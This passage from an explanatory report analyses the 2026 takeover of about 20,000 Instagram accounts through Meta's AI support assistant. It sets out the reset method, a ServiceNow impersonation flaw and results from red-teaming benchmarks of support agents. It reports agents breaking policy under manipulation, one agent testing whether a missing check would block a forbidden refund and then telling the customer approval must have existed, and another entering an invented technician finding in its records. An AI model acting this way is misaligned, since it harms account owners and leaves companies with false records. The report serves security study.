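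Meta described the failure in letters to state attorneys general, who collect reports of data breaches. Reporters relied mostly on victims' statements and on videos and messages that the hackers posted. Meta and the reporters agree on the central mistake but differ on several other points.

### The assistant before the takeovers

Meta was under pressure to do something about lost accounts. In March 2024 a group of state attorneys general wrote to the company about a rise in account takeovers, asking how many there had been in the past five years, what Meta thought was causing the increase and how many staff worked on the problem (National Association of Attorneys General, 2024).

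On 4 December 2025 Meta acknowledged that its support "hasn't always met expectations" and said it was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook. It also reported that new account hacks on Facebook and Instagram had fallen by more than 30% in a year. It gave only the percentage, so the 2026 takeovers cannot be compared with the number of hacks in a normal year.

Meta released the assistant more widely on 19 March 2026. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) listed password resets among the things the assistant could do on Facebook, and said these actions would come to Instagram "in the future". But Meta had also started offering the assistant to people who could not sign in to Facebook or Instagram, beginning with "select cases in the US and Canada". Helping these people is riskier because, unlike users who are already signed in, they have given no evidence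 that they own the account.

In its letters, Meta called the tool that failed "High Touch Support", an AI-assisted recovery system for locked-out Instagram users. News reports treat it and the AI support assistant as the same product, and the description fits the sign-in help that Meta announced in March. Meta did not explain how High Touch Support relates to the assistant.

### How the reset went wrong

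Meta's fullest explanation is its *Incident Notification* (2026), a 5 June letter to Nebraska's attorney general. A locked-out user could ask the AI support assistant to send a password reset link to their email address. The system should have rejected the request if that address differed from the one on the account, but because of a bug it did not compare them properly and sent the link to the address the user had given. Whoever opened the link could choose a new password. Meta said the bug was in "a separate code path" and maintained that the assistant itself had worked as intended.

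Pro-Iranian hackers posted a video on Telegram that shows a slightly different sequence. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the person in the video used a VPN to make the connection appear to come from near the account owner's hometown. The person started a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account* describes how the option to reset the password appeared once the person had entered the code in the chat. TechCrunch checked the mailbox in the video, which anyone could open, and found that the code had arrived there.

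Meta described a link, but the video shows a code. It is also unclear whether the hackers' email addresses stayed on the accounts. Meta later advised users to check for recent changes to their email addresses and phone numbers, so it apparently had not ruled this out.

The use of a VPN suggests that Instagram was running the kind of risk check that Büttner and colleagues found at Google and Amazon. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reports that the assistant relied on location to decide whether to help. Meta's letter did not mention location. If the reports are right, the check would have been weak protection for public officials, since anyone can look up which city a mayor lives in.

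In its March announcement, Meta described an AI system that prevented a takeover after detecting a sign-in from a new location, a password change and edits to the profile. An intruder can avoid the first of these signs by using a VPN server in the account owner's city. Meta has not explained whether the system was monitoring the accounts that people took over through the support tool.

### From discovery to notification

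Meta discovered the flaw on Sunday 31 May. It did not tell Nebraska how it found the flaw, but Krebs on Security reported that instructions for exploiting it were spreading through several Telegram channels that day. Meta turned off the tool the same day and cancelled the reset links it had already sent.

Press reports followed on Monday 1 June, starting with 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, posted that the issue "has been resolved". Four days later, Meta wrote to Nebraska that it would fix the email check before relaunching the tool. So on 1 June, Meta had apparently taken the tool out of service but not yet repaired the check. Turning the tool off was enough to stop the attack if nobody could still reach it, but some hackers claimed it was still reachable.

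Reuters reported in *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) that Meta's shares fell by more than 5% after the breach, but that investors were already worried about how much the company was spending on AI.

Meta put every account it thought the hackers might have entered behind a security checkpoint, which required users to prove their identity again, and told the owners to reset their passwords. Some owners had already been locked out, and several told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about the problem. Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher, told Reuters that she got her account back in 5 to 10 minutes. Her experience may not be typical, because she used to work at Meta and reporters were already covering her case.

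Meta's message to users, *Notice of security incident* (2026), is dated 12 June, but its filing with Maine's attorney general said it notified people on 19 June. Users therefore waited between 12 and 19 days after the discovery for a full explanation, although many had already received a password reset message or a warning of suspicious activity.

Meta told the account owners that an intruder might have seen their contact details, date of birth, posts and direct messages. If an owner had connected the Instagram account to Facebook or Threads, Meta's text-based social network, the intruder might have got into those accounts too. An official's direct messages would probably be the most sensitive of this information, because people write to officials privately about matters that neither side expects to become public. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what personal information, if any,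 the intruders had looked at.

### How many accounts

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list a total of 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine. Whittaker published the figure on 6 June, a few days after Stone declined to tell TechCrunch how many users had lost their accounts.

In the Nebraska letter, which covers 37 users there, Meta counted users without two-factor authentication whose password had been reset through the tool and whose account an unauthorised person had probably got into. The total presumably uses the same definition. Meta called the number an upper bound because some of these resets may have come from the accounts' real owners, who had forgotten their passwords and used the tool as intended.

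The number is an upper limit only for what Meta set out to count. It excludes accounts with two-factor authentication where the hackers reset the password but got no further. It also excludes anything that happened before 17 April, when Meta says the breach began, or after 31 May.

Over the 44 days between those dates, the average was about 460 accounts a day, or roughly one every three minutes. The true pace was probably uneven. MacRumors (2026) reports that takeovers increased when the method became public, and it became widely known only at the end. Meta has not published daily figures. If the thefts were spread evenly, Meta failed to notice hundreds of resets a day going to unfamiliar addresses for six weeks. If most of them happened on the last weekend, its staff reacted fairly quickly to most of the attack, after missing a much smaller problem.

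Meta did not say on the Maine form whether the 20,225 people were all in the United States. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) places them all there, but nothing in Meta's filing supports this. By a rough estimate, Maine and Nebraska would have had about three times as many affected accounts as Meta reported if all the accounts were American and spread evenly across the population.

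| State | Share of US population | Accounts Meta reported | Accounts expected if all 20,225 were American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 0.41% | 30 | 83 |
| Nebraska | 0.59% | 37 | 119 |

The gap is too large to be chance. If the other states had a similar rate, around 6,700 of the accounts would belong to Americans and the remaining two thirds to people abroad.

This estimate is uncertain because Maine and Nebraska are small states, and thieves looking for valuable accounts might find more of them in California or New York. Meta had also first offered its help for locked-out users in the United States and Canada, so a mostly foreign total would make sense only if it had expanded the service by April or May, as it said it would. A worldwide count still seems more likely. The number of affected users in a large state such as Texas would largely settle the question.

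### The official accounts

Over the last weekend of May, intruders posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and of John Bentivegna, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, the service's most senior enlisted member. The Obama White House account is an archive of his administration's posts, separate from his personal account, and nobody had posted on it since 2017. According to Engadget, the intruders put up an AI-generated image with a message that translates as "the White House is under Shiites' control", referring to the branch of Islam that most Iranians follow.

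The defacements were brief, and nobody seems to have reported any harm beyond embarrassment. Both accounts had names that readers would associate with the US government, but the intruders used them for messages that few people could have taken as genuine. A more plausible message would have been harder to recognise as false.

It is not certain that either takeover went through the support tool. Meta confirmed that someone hacked the Obama account but disputed that they used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, which cites TechCrunch. Meta does not seem to have offered another explanation. Krebs on Security reports that the Telegram account that posted the video of the method also linked to screenshots of the defaced accounts. This connects the people who knew the method with the defacements, but they could have got into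 the Obama account some other way or claimed somebody else's work. Meta should know the answer because it can check its own records of resets, but it would also benefit if the best-known account in the story had nothing to do with its AI product.

404 Media pointed out that the takeover of Bentivegna's account coincided with the hackers' claims, and SecurityWeek listed him among the reported victims. Neither outlet quoted Meta or the Space Force confirming how the takeover happened. Meta has not said how many of the 20,225 people held public office.

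### The trade in short usernames

Many of the hackers wanted money and had no apparent interest in politics. Instagram's earliest users registered short names and common words, which collectors call "OG" (for "original") usernames. The attackers who broke into Twitter in 2020 also went after short usernames.

The Telegram channels advertised apparently stolen usernames, including first names and names of countries, according to The Next Web. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers claimed the usernames they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars. The hackers had reason to exaggerate because they were selling the usernames, but The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* also puts the price of the most desirable ones in six figures. MacRumors quotes a security researcher who said that sellers "made lots of $$$". Albert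 Renshaw, a developer who owned @albert, was among the people who lost accounts.

Sellers have a reason to keep a method like this secret, because it stops working once the company finds out. This may help explain why the flaw stayed open for six weeks. The people who defaced the official accounts wanted attention, and getting it probably helped end the thefts.

Before 2026, a thief who wanted a short username usually had to trick the owner, break into the owner's email or arrange a SIM swap. The Instagram method didn't involve contacting the owner or a phone company, which made it worth using on thousands of accounts.

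### Whether two-factor authentication held

Instagram still asked for the second factor after a password reset, so an intruder could get into an account only if it lacked two-factor authentication, according to Meta.

Hackers could request password resets for accounts with two-factor authentication but could not take those accounts over, according to Engadget's 10 June correction to its story. The hackers who made the video also said that their method failed against protected accounts, and they had no obvious reason to understate what they could do. The Decoder, however, reported that the hackers had bypassed two-factor authentication entirely.

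The main evidence against Meta's explanation comes from Wong. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports her claim that she lost a second account, with a four-letter username, even though it had two-factor authentication. That loss does not fit the explanation unless the intruder used another method. Someone also changed the password on her main account without her knowledge, which does fit, since the tool could reset a protected account's password without letting the intruder in.

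Meta's total of 20,225 doesn't show whether the hackers got into any accounts protected by two-factor authentication, because Meta counted only accounts without it. But one disputed case is weak evidence against what both Meta and the hackers say, and two-factor authentication would probably have saved nearly all the lost accounts. Krebs on Security notes that even a code sent by text message would likely have been enough, because these intruders had not taken over anyone's phone number.

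### When the abuse began and ended

MacRumors and Engadget both cite a report by 404 Media that hackers had known about the flaw, or had been discussing it, since March. Meta dates the breach from 17 April. Both could be right if hackers discussed the method for several weeks before using it, or if they were discussing a different weakness in March. Meta has not explained how it arrived at 17 April, which could be the date of the first suspicious reset its staff found or of a software change that introduced the bug. If hackers were already taking accounts in March, the total of 20,225 is too low.

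The end date is also disputed. On Tuesday 2 June, a day after Stone said Meta had solved the problem, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels said the method still worked. Pixel Envy's *The Meta A.I.-Powered Instagram Account Takeover Problem Gets Worse* quotes TechCrunch's conclusion that the campaign "appears to have continued". According to Android Authority, some hackers claimed that Meta had only removed the button that opened the support chat, and that a program could still reach the assistant directly. Wong said both incidents on her accounts came after Meta's announcement.

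Meta told Nebraska that it had removed the faulty code from its live systems on 31 May, and gave its users the same end date. Some later reports may have come from Meta's own efforts to secure accounts. Stone warned that people might receive password reset notifications or face security questions when they signed in, which a worried user could easily mistake for an attack. The people selling usernames also had an incentive to say that their method still worked. But neither possibility would explain how a user could actually lose an account on 2 June, and no outside investigator seems to have examined such a case.

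### Relaunch, lawsuits and inquiries

Meta told users on 12 June that it had fixed the bug. It had also promised Nebraska a review of similar recovery processes across its platforms. By December 2026 it did not seem to have published the review's results or announced that the Instagram tool was back.

In September 2026 Meta's *Customer support* page still advertised the assistant as a way to reset a password and regain access to an account, and did not mention the takeovers. The page described the help for locked-out users in almost the same words as in March, including that it was starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. Meta may have quietly relaunched the tool or left the old text in place.

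No lawsuit over the Instagram takeovers has come to light, but an older case suggests that victims could have trouble showing a breach of contract. Law360's *Isgur v. Meta Platforms, Inc* covers a proposed class action by Facebook users who allege that Meta lets hackers take over accounts while it profits from users' data. In January 2026 Judge William Orrick dismissed the suit because the users had not shown a workable contract claim, but he let them try again. MLex's *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions* (2026) reports that in June Meta argued that a third amended complaint, apparently in the same case, still had the same defects. Instagram users would have some help from Meta's letters, in which the company acknowledged that a bug in its system sent the reset links to strangers.

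State officials received Meta's breach notices, but none seems to have announced an investigation. Congress has shown more interest in a different security failure. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in August 2026 after the AI model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another organisation's systems during a test. She asked him to explain in detail by 7 September how Meta had isolated and monitored the model. She did not mention the Instagram accounts, and no other member of Congress seems to have questioned Meta about them in public.

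## Was the fault in the AI model or in the checks around it?

Meta blames the Instagram takeovers on a bug in ordinary software, while several security experts blame the AI model or the power Meta gave it. The published facts point mainly to the software around the model, which sent password resets to people who had not shown they owned the accounts. But the worry about models is well founded, because in recent experiments simulated customers have often talked AI support agents into breaking their rules.

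### Two explanations

Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that the support tool "functioned as intended" and blamed the failed email check on separate code. The repair it promised fits this explanation. Meta planned to fix the check at the entry point to Instagram's recovery process, and did not mention changing the model or its instructions.

Experts who spoke to Reuters called the attack a prompt injection, meaning text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Engin Kirda, a professor at Northeastern University, said that scams used to target people and now target AI agents too. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and just as easy to trick.

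Brian Westnedge of the cybersecurity firm Red Sift told Reuters that the model "was given privileged actions without privileged access controls". If he is right, the wording of the hackers' request hardly matters, because Meta let a chat program reset passwords without making other software confirm who was asking.

### How well each explanation fits

Prompt injection does not fit the evidence well. In the hackers' video, the person simply asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address, as a locked-out user might. That would count as prompt injection only if Meta had instructed the model to refuse such requests, and Meta has not published the instructions. Reuters mentioned a clearer example, in which someone tricked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into selling a Tahoe SUV for $1, a sale no dealer would have wanted.

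Meta's explanation is also incomplete. People who have lost their old mailbox need the reset sent to a different address, which will never match the one on file. SecurityWeek reported that Meta had connected the assistant to its account systems partly so that it could re-link email addresses. If so, comparing addresses cannot have been the only safeguard, because it would have blocked the people the feature was for. They would have needed another way to prove ownership, and Meta has not described one. If the assistant was never meant to re-link addresses, it is odd that it did so on request in the video.

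Meta was promoting its AI assistant, so it had a reason to place the fault elsewhere. Reuters published its analysis two days before Meta's letter, so its experts did not know about the failed address check.

Westnedge's criticism is compatible with Meta's explanation, because both describe a missing or broken authorization check. Such a check is a rule, enforced by ordinary software, that decides whether a requester is allowed to have an action done. Meta can say that the tool worked as intended only if "the tool" means the chat program and excludes the code that acted on its requests.

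### The confused deputy

SecurityWeek called the Instagram flaw a "confused deputy" problem, a kind of failure much older than AI support agents. The term dates to 1988, when the software architect Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, described an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into something a computer can run. The compiler could write an optional report to any file the customer named. Tymshare had also given it permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for the report. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked that the compiler had permission to write in that directory and opened the file, and the report overwrote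 the bills.

Hardy asked who was to blame. The code that wrote the report was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler extra permission for an unrelated purpose. The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. The compiler was acting for both the customer and Tymshare and had no way to indicate which of them a request came from.

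Tymshare first added a way for a program to choose which of its two permissions to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred a "capability", a single token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have had no token to hand over, so knowing the file's name would not have helped.

On Instagram, the stranger supplied a username, and Meta's software used its own authority to enable a password reset without establishing that the stranger had any right to the account. Hardy's story also suggests how competent engineers could make this mistake. A reset function that only sends messages to the address on file is safe without comparing addresses, but it becomes unsafe when a new tool starts passing it addresses that strangers have typed. Meta has not said whether its bug arose this way.

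The compiler in the original confused deputy example had no language model to manipulate, so calling the Instagram assistant a confused deputy leaves open whether the hackers manipulated its model. It does mean that the takeovers could have happened even if the model had followed every instruction.

### Three ways to fail

An AI support agent can give a stranger access in at least three ways. The software around it may lack an authorization check. Someone may talk the model into breaking a rule that only the model enforces. Or a thief may steal the credentials the agent's software uses to reach other systems, without ever talking to the agent. A better model would help with the second problem but do little about the others.

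### A missing check at ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run their internal help desks. Its Virtual Agent is a chatbot that employees can use from Slack or Microsoft Teams to order equipment or file a support ticket. ServiceNow later let users send requests to its newer AI agents through the same channel. In October 2025 Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an outsider who knew only a user's email address could use the channel to pose as that user.

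The flaw came from two shortcuts in the identity checks. Outside programs identified themselves with a secret code, but ServiceNow had shipped the same code to every customer. The system then matched each person to an account by email address, without asking for a password or second factor. Many public officials' work email addresses are on a government website.

Costello thought the impersonation posed little risk by itself, because an impostor could send messages to support staff in someone else's name but could not see the replies. The danger came from what the AI agents could do. One example agent, which ServiceNow supplied with the product, could create records anywhere in a customer's system. Costello posed as an administrator and got it to create a new account with full administrator powers. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but Costello could send the approval himself.

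The model had no sign that anything was wrong, because the system had identified the requests as coming from an administrator. Asking the user for confirmation is a sensible precaution against the model misunderstanding a request, but it doesn't help when the user is an impostor.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it within a week by changing the credentials and removing the powerful example agent. Customers who ran the software themselves had to install an update. TechInformed noted that this happened months before the public heard about the flaw. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January 2026 with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

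AppOmni called the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found, but it sells protection for ServiceNow's AI agents. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reported no known attacks, and the US agency CISA had recorded none two days after the flaw became public.

### Stolen keys at Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Customers connected Drift to the systems where they kept their records, often Salesforce, a widely used customer database. Each connection relied on a token, a string of characters that one service sends to another instead of signing in. Anyone who holds a token can use the connection without the owner's password or second factor.

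*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how thieves used stolen Drift tokens from 8 to 18 August 2025 to copy large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce databases. The thieves took records of customers, users and support cases, then searched them for passwords and keys to other services. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google, where the researchers work, counted more than 700 organisations that might have lost data.

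Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the Drift tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Salesloft had first indicated that customers who did not use Salesforce were safe.

The thieves didn't need to talk to the chat agent, and Google didn't trace any of this to a flaw in Salesforce. Blaming AI would be a stretch, since any program that connects two databases needs similar keys. But a company that wants a support agent to look up and change accounts has to give its software lasting access to them, and that access is valuable to thieves.

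### How well models follow a company's rules

Researchers usually test AI support agents in a simulated company with invented customers. One language model plays the customer, and the model under test plays the support agent, with a written policy to follow and tools that can change the company's records.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an influential early test of customer-service agents, had 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each task had only one correct outcome, so a program could check the final state of the database against it. The tools enforced some of the companies' rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that wasn't in the customer's profile. Other rules, such as how many bags a passenger could check in free, were only in the written policy, and the model had to apply them itself.

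GPT-4o, then one of the best models available, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues also wanted to know how often a model would succeed every time it faced the same task. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimated chance that k attempts all succeed is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. A model that succeeds in seven attempts out of eight scores 0.875 for a single attempt and 21/28, or 0.75, for two. For eight it scores zero. Averaged over all the shop tasks, GPT-4o's score for eight attempts was under 25%.

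These customers were honest, so the failures were simply mistakes, and current models make far fewer of them. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, lists flaws in the original, including unsolvable tasks and a scoring method that inflates some models' results. The scoring could also miss broken rules. An agent that processed a correct return without first getting the customer's explicit agreement would still pass.

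*CRMArena-Pro* (2025) covered a wider range of business tasks and also tested whether models recognised that some information was confidential. Leading models completed about 58% of tasks when they received everything in one message and about 35% when they had to hold a conversation. They showed almost no awareness of confidentiality. A support agent with that weakness could give an impostor the extra personal details needed for the next call.

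### What happens when the customer is hostile

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, replaced the honest customer with one trying to get something the policy forbade. Their attacking program planned its arguments around the company's policy and did better than emotional pressure or the stock tricks that circulate online. Simple defences helped but did not stop it. A real impostor would not usually have the policy, though repeated calls can reveal much of it.

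The largest test used people as the attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a public competition that the company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for a share of $171,800 by trying to get 22 AI models to break their rules in 44 invented workplaces. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded, and every model eventually broke its rules.

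The success rate depended heavily on where the attack came from. When contestants typed to the model directly, 5.7% of sessions succeeded. When they hid instructions in something the model would read, such as a document or web page, 27.1% did. Someone trying to steal an account through a support chat is in the first position, and for forbidden actions the direct rate was only 4.2%. An impostor can keep trying, however. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

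1 − (1 − p)^k

which for p = 4.2% comes to about 35% after ten attempts and 88% after fifty. Real attempts are not independent, and few impostors are as skilled as competitors chasing prize money. Still, a refusal rate that sounds excellent for one conversation may be poor protection for an account that someone badly wants.

A more recent test, *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to account recovery. It has only three help-desk tasks, including one in which a caller claims a manager's authority to change an email address. Across 14 models, the failure rate on these tasks was 4.0% when the model worked through the case alone and 16.9% when it also had to deal with a simulated user. One of the tasks involved a genuine customer who deserved a refund, and failing that customer counted as a successful attack, so 16.9% is not purely the rate at which callers fooled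 the models.

Larger models did not reliably do better. Across all the attack types in the study, GPT-5 failed in 65% of trials with a simulated user and the older GPT-4.1 in 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 9%.

### The newest results

The most detailed evidence is from *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), which simulated a shop whose support agent had 33 tools. In each of 17 basic scenarios, a customer played by GPT-5.6 Sol wanted something that the agent's written policy explicitly prohibited. The customer could not see the policy but had a plausible story, and changed tactics whenever the agent resisted. After running out of tactics, the customer usually asked for something legitimate, which the agent was supposed to provide.

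The researchers also tried having the customer finish an unrelated, harmless request before starting the attack. In other runs they added one of two safeguards. The first was software that checked each proposed change using the shop's records. The second was another copy of the model, which read the whole conversation and could block the change.

| Model acting as support agent | Failures, no safeguard | Failures after a harmless first request | Failures with software checks | Failures with a second model checking |
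|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 42% | 27% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 51% | 27% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 51% | 29% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 66% | 31% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47% | 64% | 35% | 33% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 64% | 37% | 35% |
| Average | 39% | 56% | 31% | 30% |

These figures overstate how often the attacks succeeded, because an agent could also fail by refusing the legitimate request at the end. Without safeguards, agents took forbidden actions or made unauthorised changes in 17.3% of the attacks. Software checks cut that to 8.4%, and the second model cut it to 6.6%. The software checks never permanently blocked a legitimate change, but the second model did so in 8.1% of the conversations with honest customers.

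One scenario combined a change of recovery email with a password reset. Claude Opus 4.8 failed all five of the cases that the researchers could score, and Gemini 3.5 Flash failed all seven. In the remaining cases, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to play the impostor. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 took over the part, Opus and Gemini failed those too. The cases were copies of a single scenario with different names and details, so they show only one weakness. Some failures may also have been harmless to the account's owner, since in a similar password-reset task the mistake was sending the link to the address on file when the policy called for a manual review.

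Even so, an AI model can fail as consistently as buggy software. The fact that strangers got into thousands of Instagram accounts is not by itself evidence that the fault was in Meta's ordinary software.

In one conversation with DeepSeek-V3.2, the customer wanted a refund as store credit sent to a new email address, which the policy allowed only with prior approval. The agent refused twice. After the customer suggested that the agent's records might be out of date, the agent planned in its reasoning log to try issuing the credit and see whether the system would reject it. The system had no such check, so $129.99 went to the new address, and the agent told the customer that the approval must have existed after all. Because the model broke its rule by relying on a missing check, a company investigating such a case could reasonably blame either the model or the software.

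Agents that spot a trick can still verify identity badly. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two AI agents recognised a manipulative email and refused to act on it. To make sure, they asked the supposed sender's account on Discord, a chat service. If an intruder had controlled that account, the intruder would have answered. Someone who hijacked an official's account could likewise use it to confirm a false identity.

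### What the experiments leave out

Hashemi Rad and colleagues assumed that the tools and the database behind their agent worked properly. An agent could therefore get a perfect score and still run on software with a flaw like the one Meta described. None of these tests cover stolen tokens either. They measure how models handle conversations, which may not have been the weak point at Instagram and certainly wasn't at Drift.

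The test companies are also simpler than real ones. A real recovery service can consider the user's location and device, and may have safeguards that outsiders don't know about. In most of the tests a language model plays the customer, and it may argue better or worse than a criminal would. Companies have since released newer models. The tests produce a failure rate per attempted attack, which is little help in estimating how many accounts people will lose, because nobody has published how often impostors try.

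None of the researchers put human support workers through the same conversations, so it is unclear whether a 17% failure rate is better or worse than that of the staff the program replaces. Most of the Princeton calls to phone companies succeeded, which suggests that people can do much worse, but those callers faced different questions and rules.

### Human and AI support desks compared

An AI support desk can serve many impostors at once. Clorox says that its attacker needed a series of phone calls to get into two employees' accounts, each call taking up a support worker's time. Meta's tool handled an average of about 460 suspect resets a day. Even a model that was harder to fool than a person could let impostors into more accounts, because they could try many more times.

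People are less uniform than software, but the difference is smaller than it seems. In the Princeton test, workers at two of the phone companies made different decisions, but at the other three all 30 calls succeeded because everyone followed the same kind of bad procedure. AI models can also respond differently to the same request, but they share weaknesses. In the public competition, attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on others, especially those from the same developer. Two companies that buy similar models may therefore be vulnerable to the same trick, whereas someone who fools a worker at one company has to tell the lie again at another.

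Programs can keep better records than human agents. Meta could go back through its resets and identify the accounts that might have been affected, whereas a company that relied on phone calls would need recordings and someone to listen to them. But an AI agent can put false information into its own records. In another of Hashemi Rad and colleagues' conversations, Mistral Large 3 shipped a $1,899 replacement sofa and gave a technician's finding as the reason, though no technician had visited. Someone auditing the order later would see nothing wrong. Even accurate records are of little use until somebody looks at them, and Meta apparently took six weeks to do so.

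Software's clearest advantage is that a company can repair it quickly. Meta shut off its tool on the day it discovered the flaw, and ServiceNow needed a week. T-Mobile told the Princeton researchers that it had stopped identifying customers by their recent calls about six months after the test. But shutting off an AI desk may leave locked-out owners who relied on it with nowhere else to go.

A model that people can talk out of its rules is harder to repair than a missing check. There may be no faulty line of code to correct, and a new instruction may protect against one attacker's story but not the next. In the *TACT-Bench* experiments, sending the model the full policy again just before the attack made almost no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash had a combined failure rate of 51.3% with the reminder and 50.4% without it.

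## Are AI agents at banks and phone companies exposed in the same way?

A phone company's AI support agent could do more damage than Meta's, because many services send password reset codes to a customer's phone number. A stranger who got the agent to move the number to a new SIM card could then take over accounts at other companies. Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T have all put AI on their customer service lines, but they have said more publicly about the calls it answers or the money it saves than about the account changes it can make. Banks have a further problem if they accept a customer's voice as proof of identity, because software can now imitate voices.

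### How many calls AI answers

Voice AI answers about half of T-Mobile's customer service calls, as Shibu (2026) reported in *‘There Were a Lot of Naysayers’*. The company's AI systems hold more than 200,000 conversations a day. T-Mobile leaves the more complex or emotional cases to support workers. A call from a customer who has lost a phone and can't sign in could count as either routine or complex.

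According to TelecomTV's *Google Cloud announces strategic partnership with Verizon to scale enterprise AI*, a reprinted press release, a Google AI platform handles most of the calls and chats that Verizon receives from consumers. "Handles" could mean anything from directing a caller to the right department to completing the caller's request. Google Cloud (2026) announced a wider partnership with Verizon in August. Verizon's chief executive, Dan Schulman, expects AI to take over much of the company's customer service, according to Fortune's *Verizon CEO Dan Schulman says AI will automate much of its customer* (2026).

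AT&T's voice and chat agents also run on Google's software. Google Cloud's *AT&T elevates customer experience with Gemini Enterprise for CX and BigQuery*, an undated customer story, says the system resolves 20% more inquiries without a person and saves about $150 million a year. Mark Austin, an AT&T vice president, called this "20% better containment", using the call-centre term for keeping callers from needing a support worker. A company that aims for high containment has a reason to let its AI agent finish difficult requests, just as pressure to work quickly encouraged human help desks to skip checks.

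### What the agents can change

T-Mobile planned early on for its AI to act on accounts. In September 2024 it announced IntentCX, built with OpenAI, and criticised older customer-service tools for their "limited ability to actually take action". T-Mobile said it would connect IntentCX to its transaction systems so that the system could take the next steps for customers. T-Mobile's *T-Life Lets You Connect to Your World, Effortlessly* (2025) introduced an AI assistant in its customer app, T-Life, that helps people upgrade a phone, compare plans and find promotions, but did not mention SIM cards or contact details.

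Verizon launched its own AI assistant in 2025 as part of a new app in which customers could manage upgrades, add lines and ask billing questions. Verizon did not make clear which of these tasks the assistant does and which customers do themselves through ordinary menus. The difference affects security because an AI agent, unlike a menu, has to interpret whatever someone types or says.

In Britain, Vodafone customers can order a replacement SIM card by calling 191 from their Vodafone phone, without speaking to an employee. Vodafone is therefore willing to automate this request, though the line may not use a language model and so may not be an AI support agent.

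| Phone company | Automated service | What the company says it helps with | Can AI replace a SIM, change contact details or lift a number lock without a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | AI on most consumer calls and chats; assistant in the app | Upgrades, new lines and billing questions, in an app that includes the assistant | Not disclosed |
| T-Mobile | AI on about half of service calls; assistant in the app | Upgrades, plan comparisons, promotions | Not disclosed |
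| AT&T | AI voice and chat agents | Sales, service and troubleshooting | Not disclosed |
| Vodafone (UK) | Automated phone line | Replacement SIM orders | Takes SIM orders, but the use of AI is not disclosed |

"Not disclosed" is weak evidence either way. A phone company might bar its AI agent from changing SIMs and see no reason to say so, or it might allow the changes and not want criminals to know. Secrecy probably offers little protection, since an impostor can call the agent and find out what it will do. A company that had ruled out SIM changes by AI could say so without helping attackers.

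Customers can also reveal what an agent does by sharing their conversations. When T-Mobile launched its first chatbot, it blocked screenshots to keep critical ones off Reddit, according to Shibu. Its chief executive told the team to allow screenshots.

### Customers who have lost their phones

An assistant inside an app usually deals with people who have already signed in. A phone line takes calls from anyone, including people who can't receive a code because their phone is lost or broken, so the company has to accept some other proof of identity. Meta faced the same difficulty when it offered its assistant to people locked out of their accounts.

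Vodafone's automated line avoids part of the problem by asking customers to call from their own number, which is some evidence that the caller has the phone. But a customer whose phone is lost or stolen needs another way to get a SIM card, and an impostor can claim that this has happened to them.

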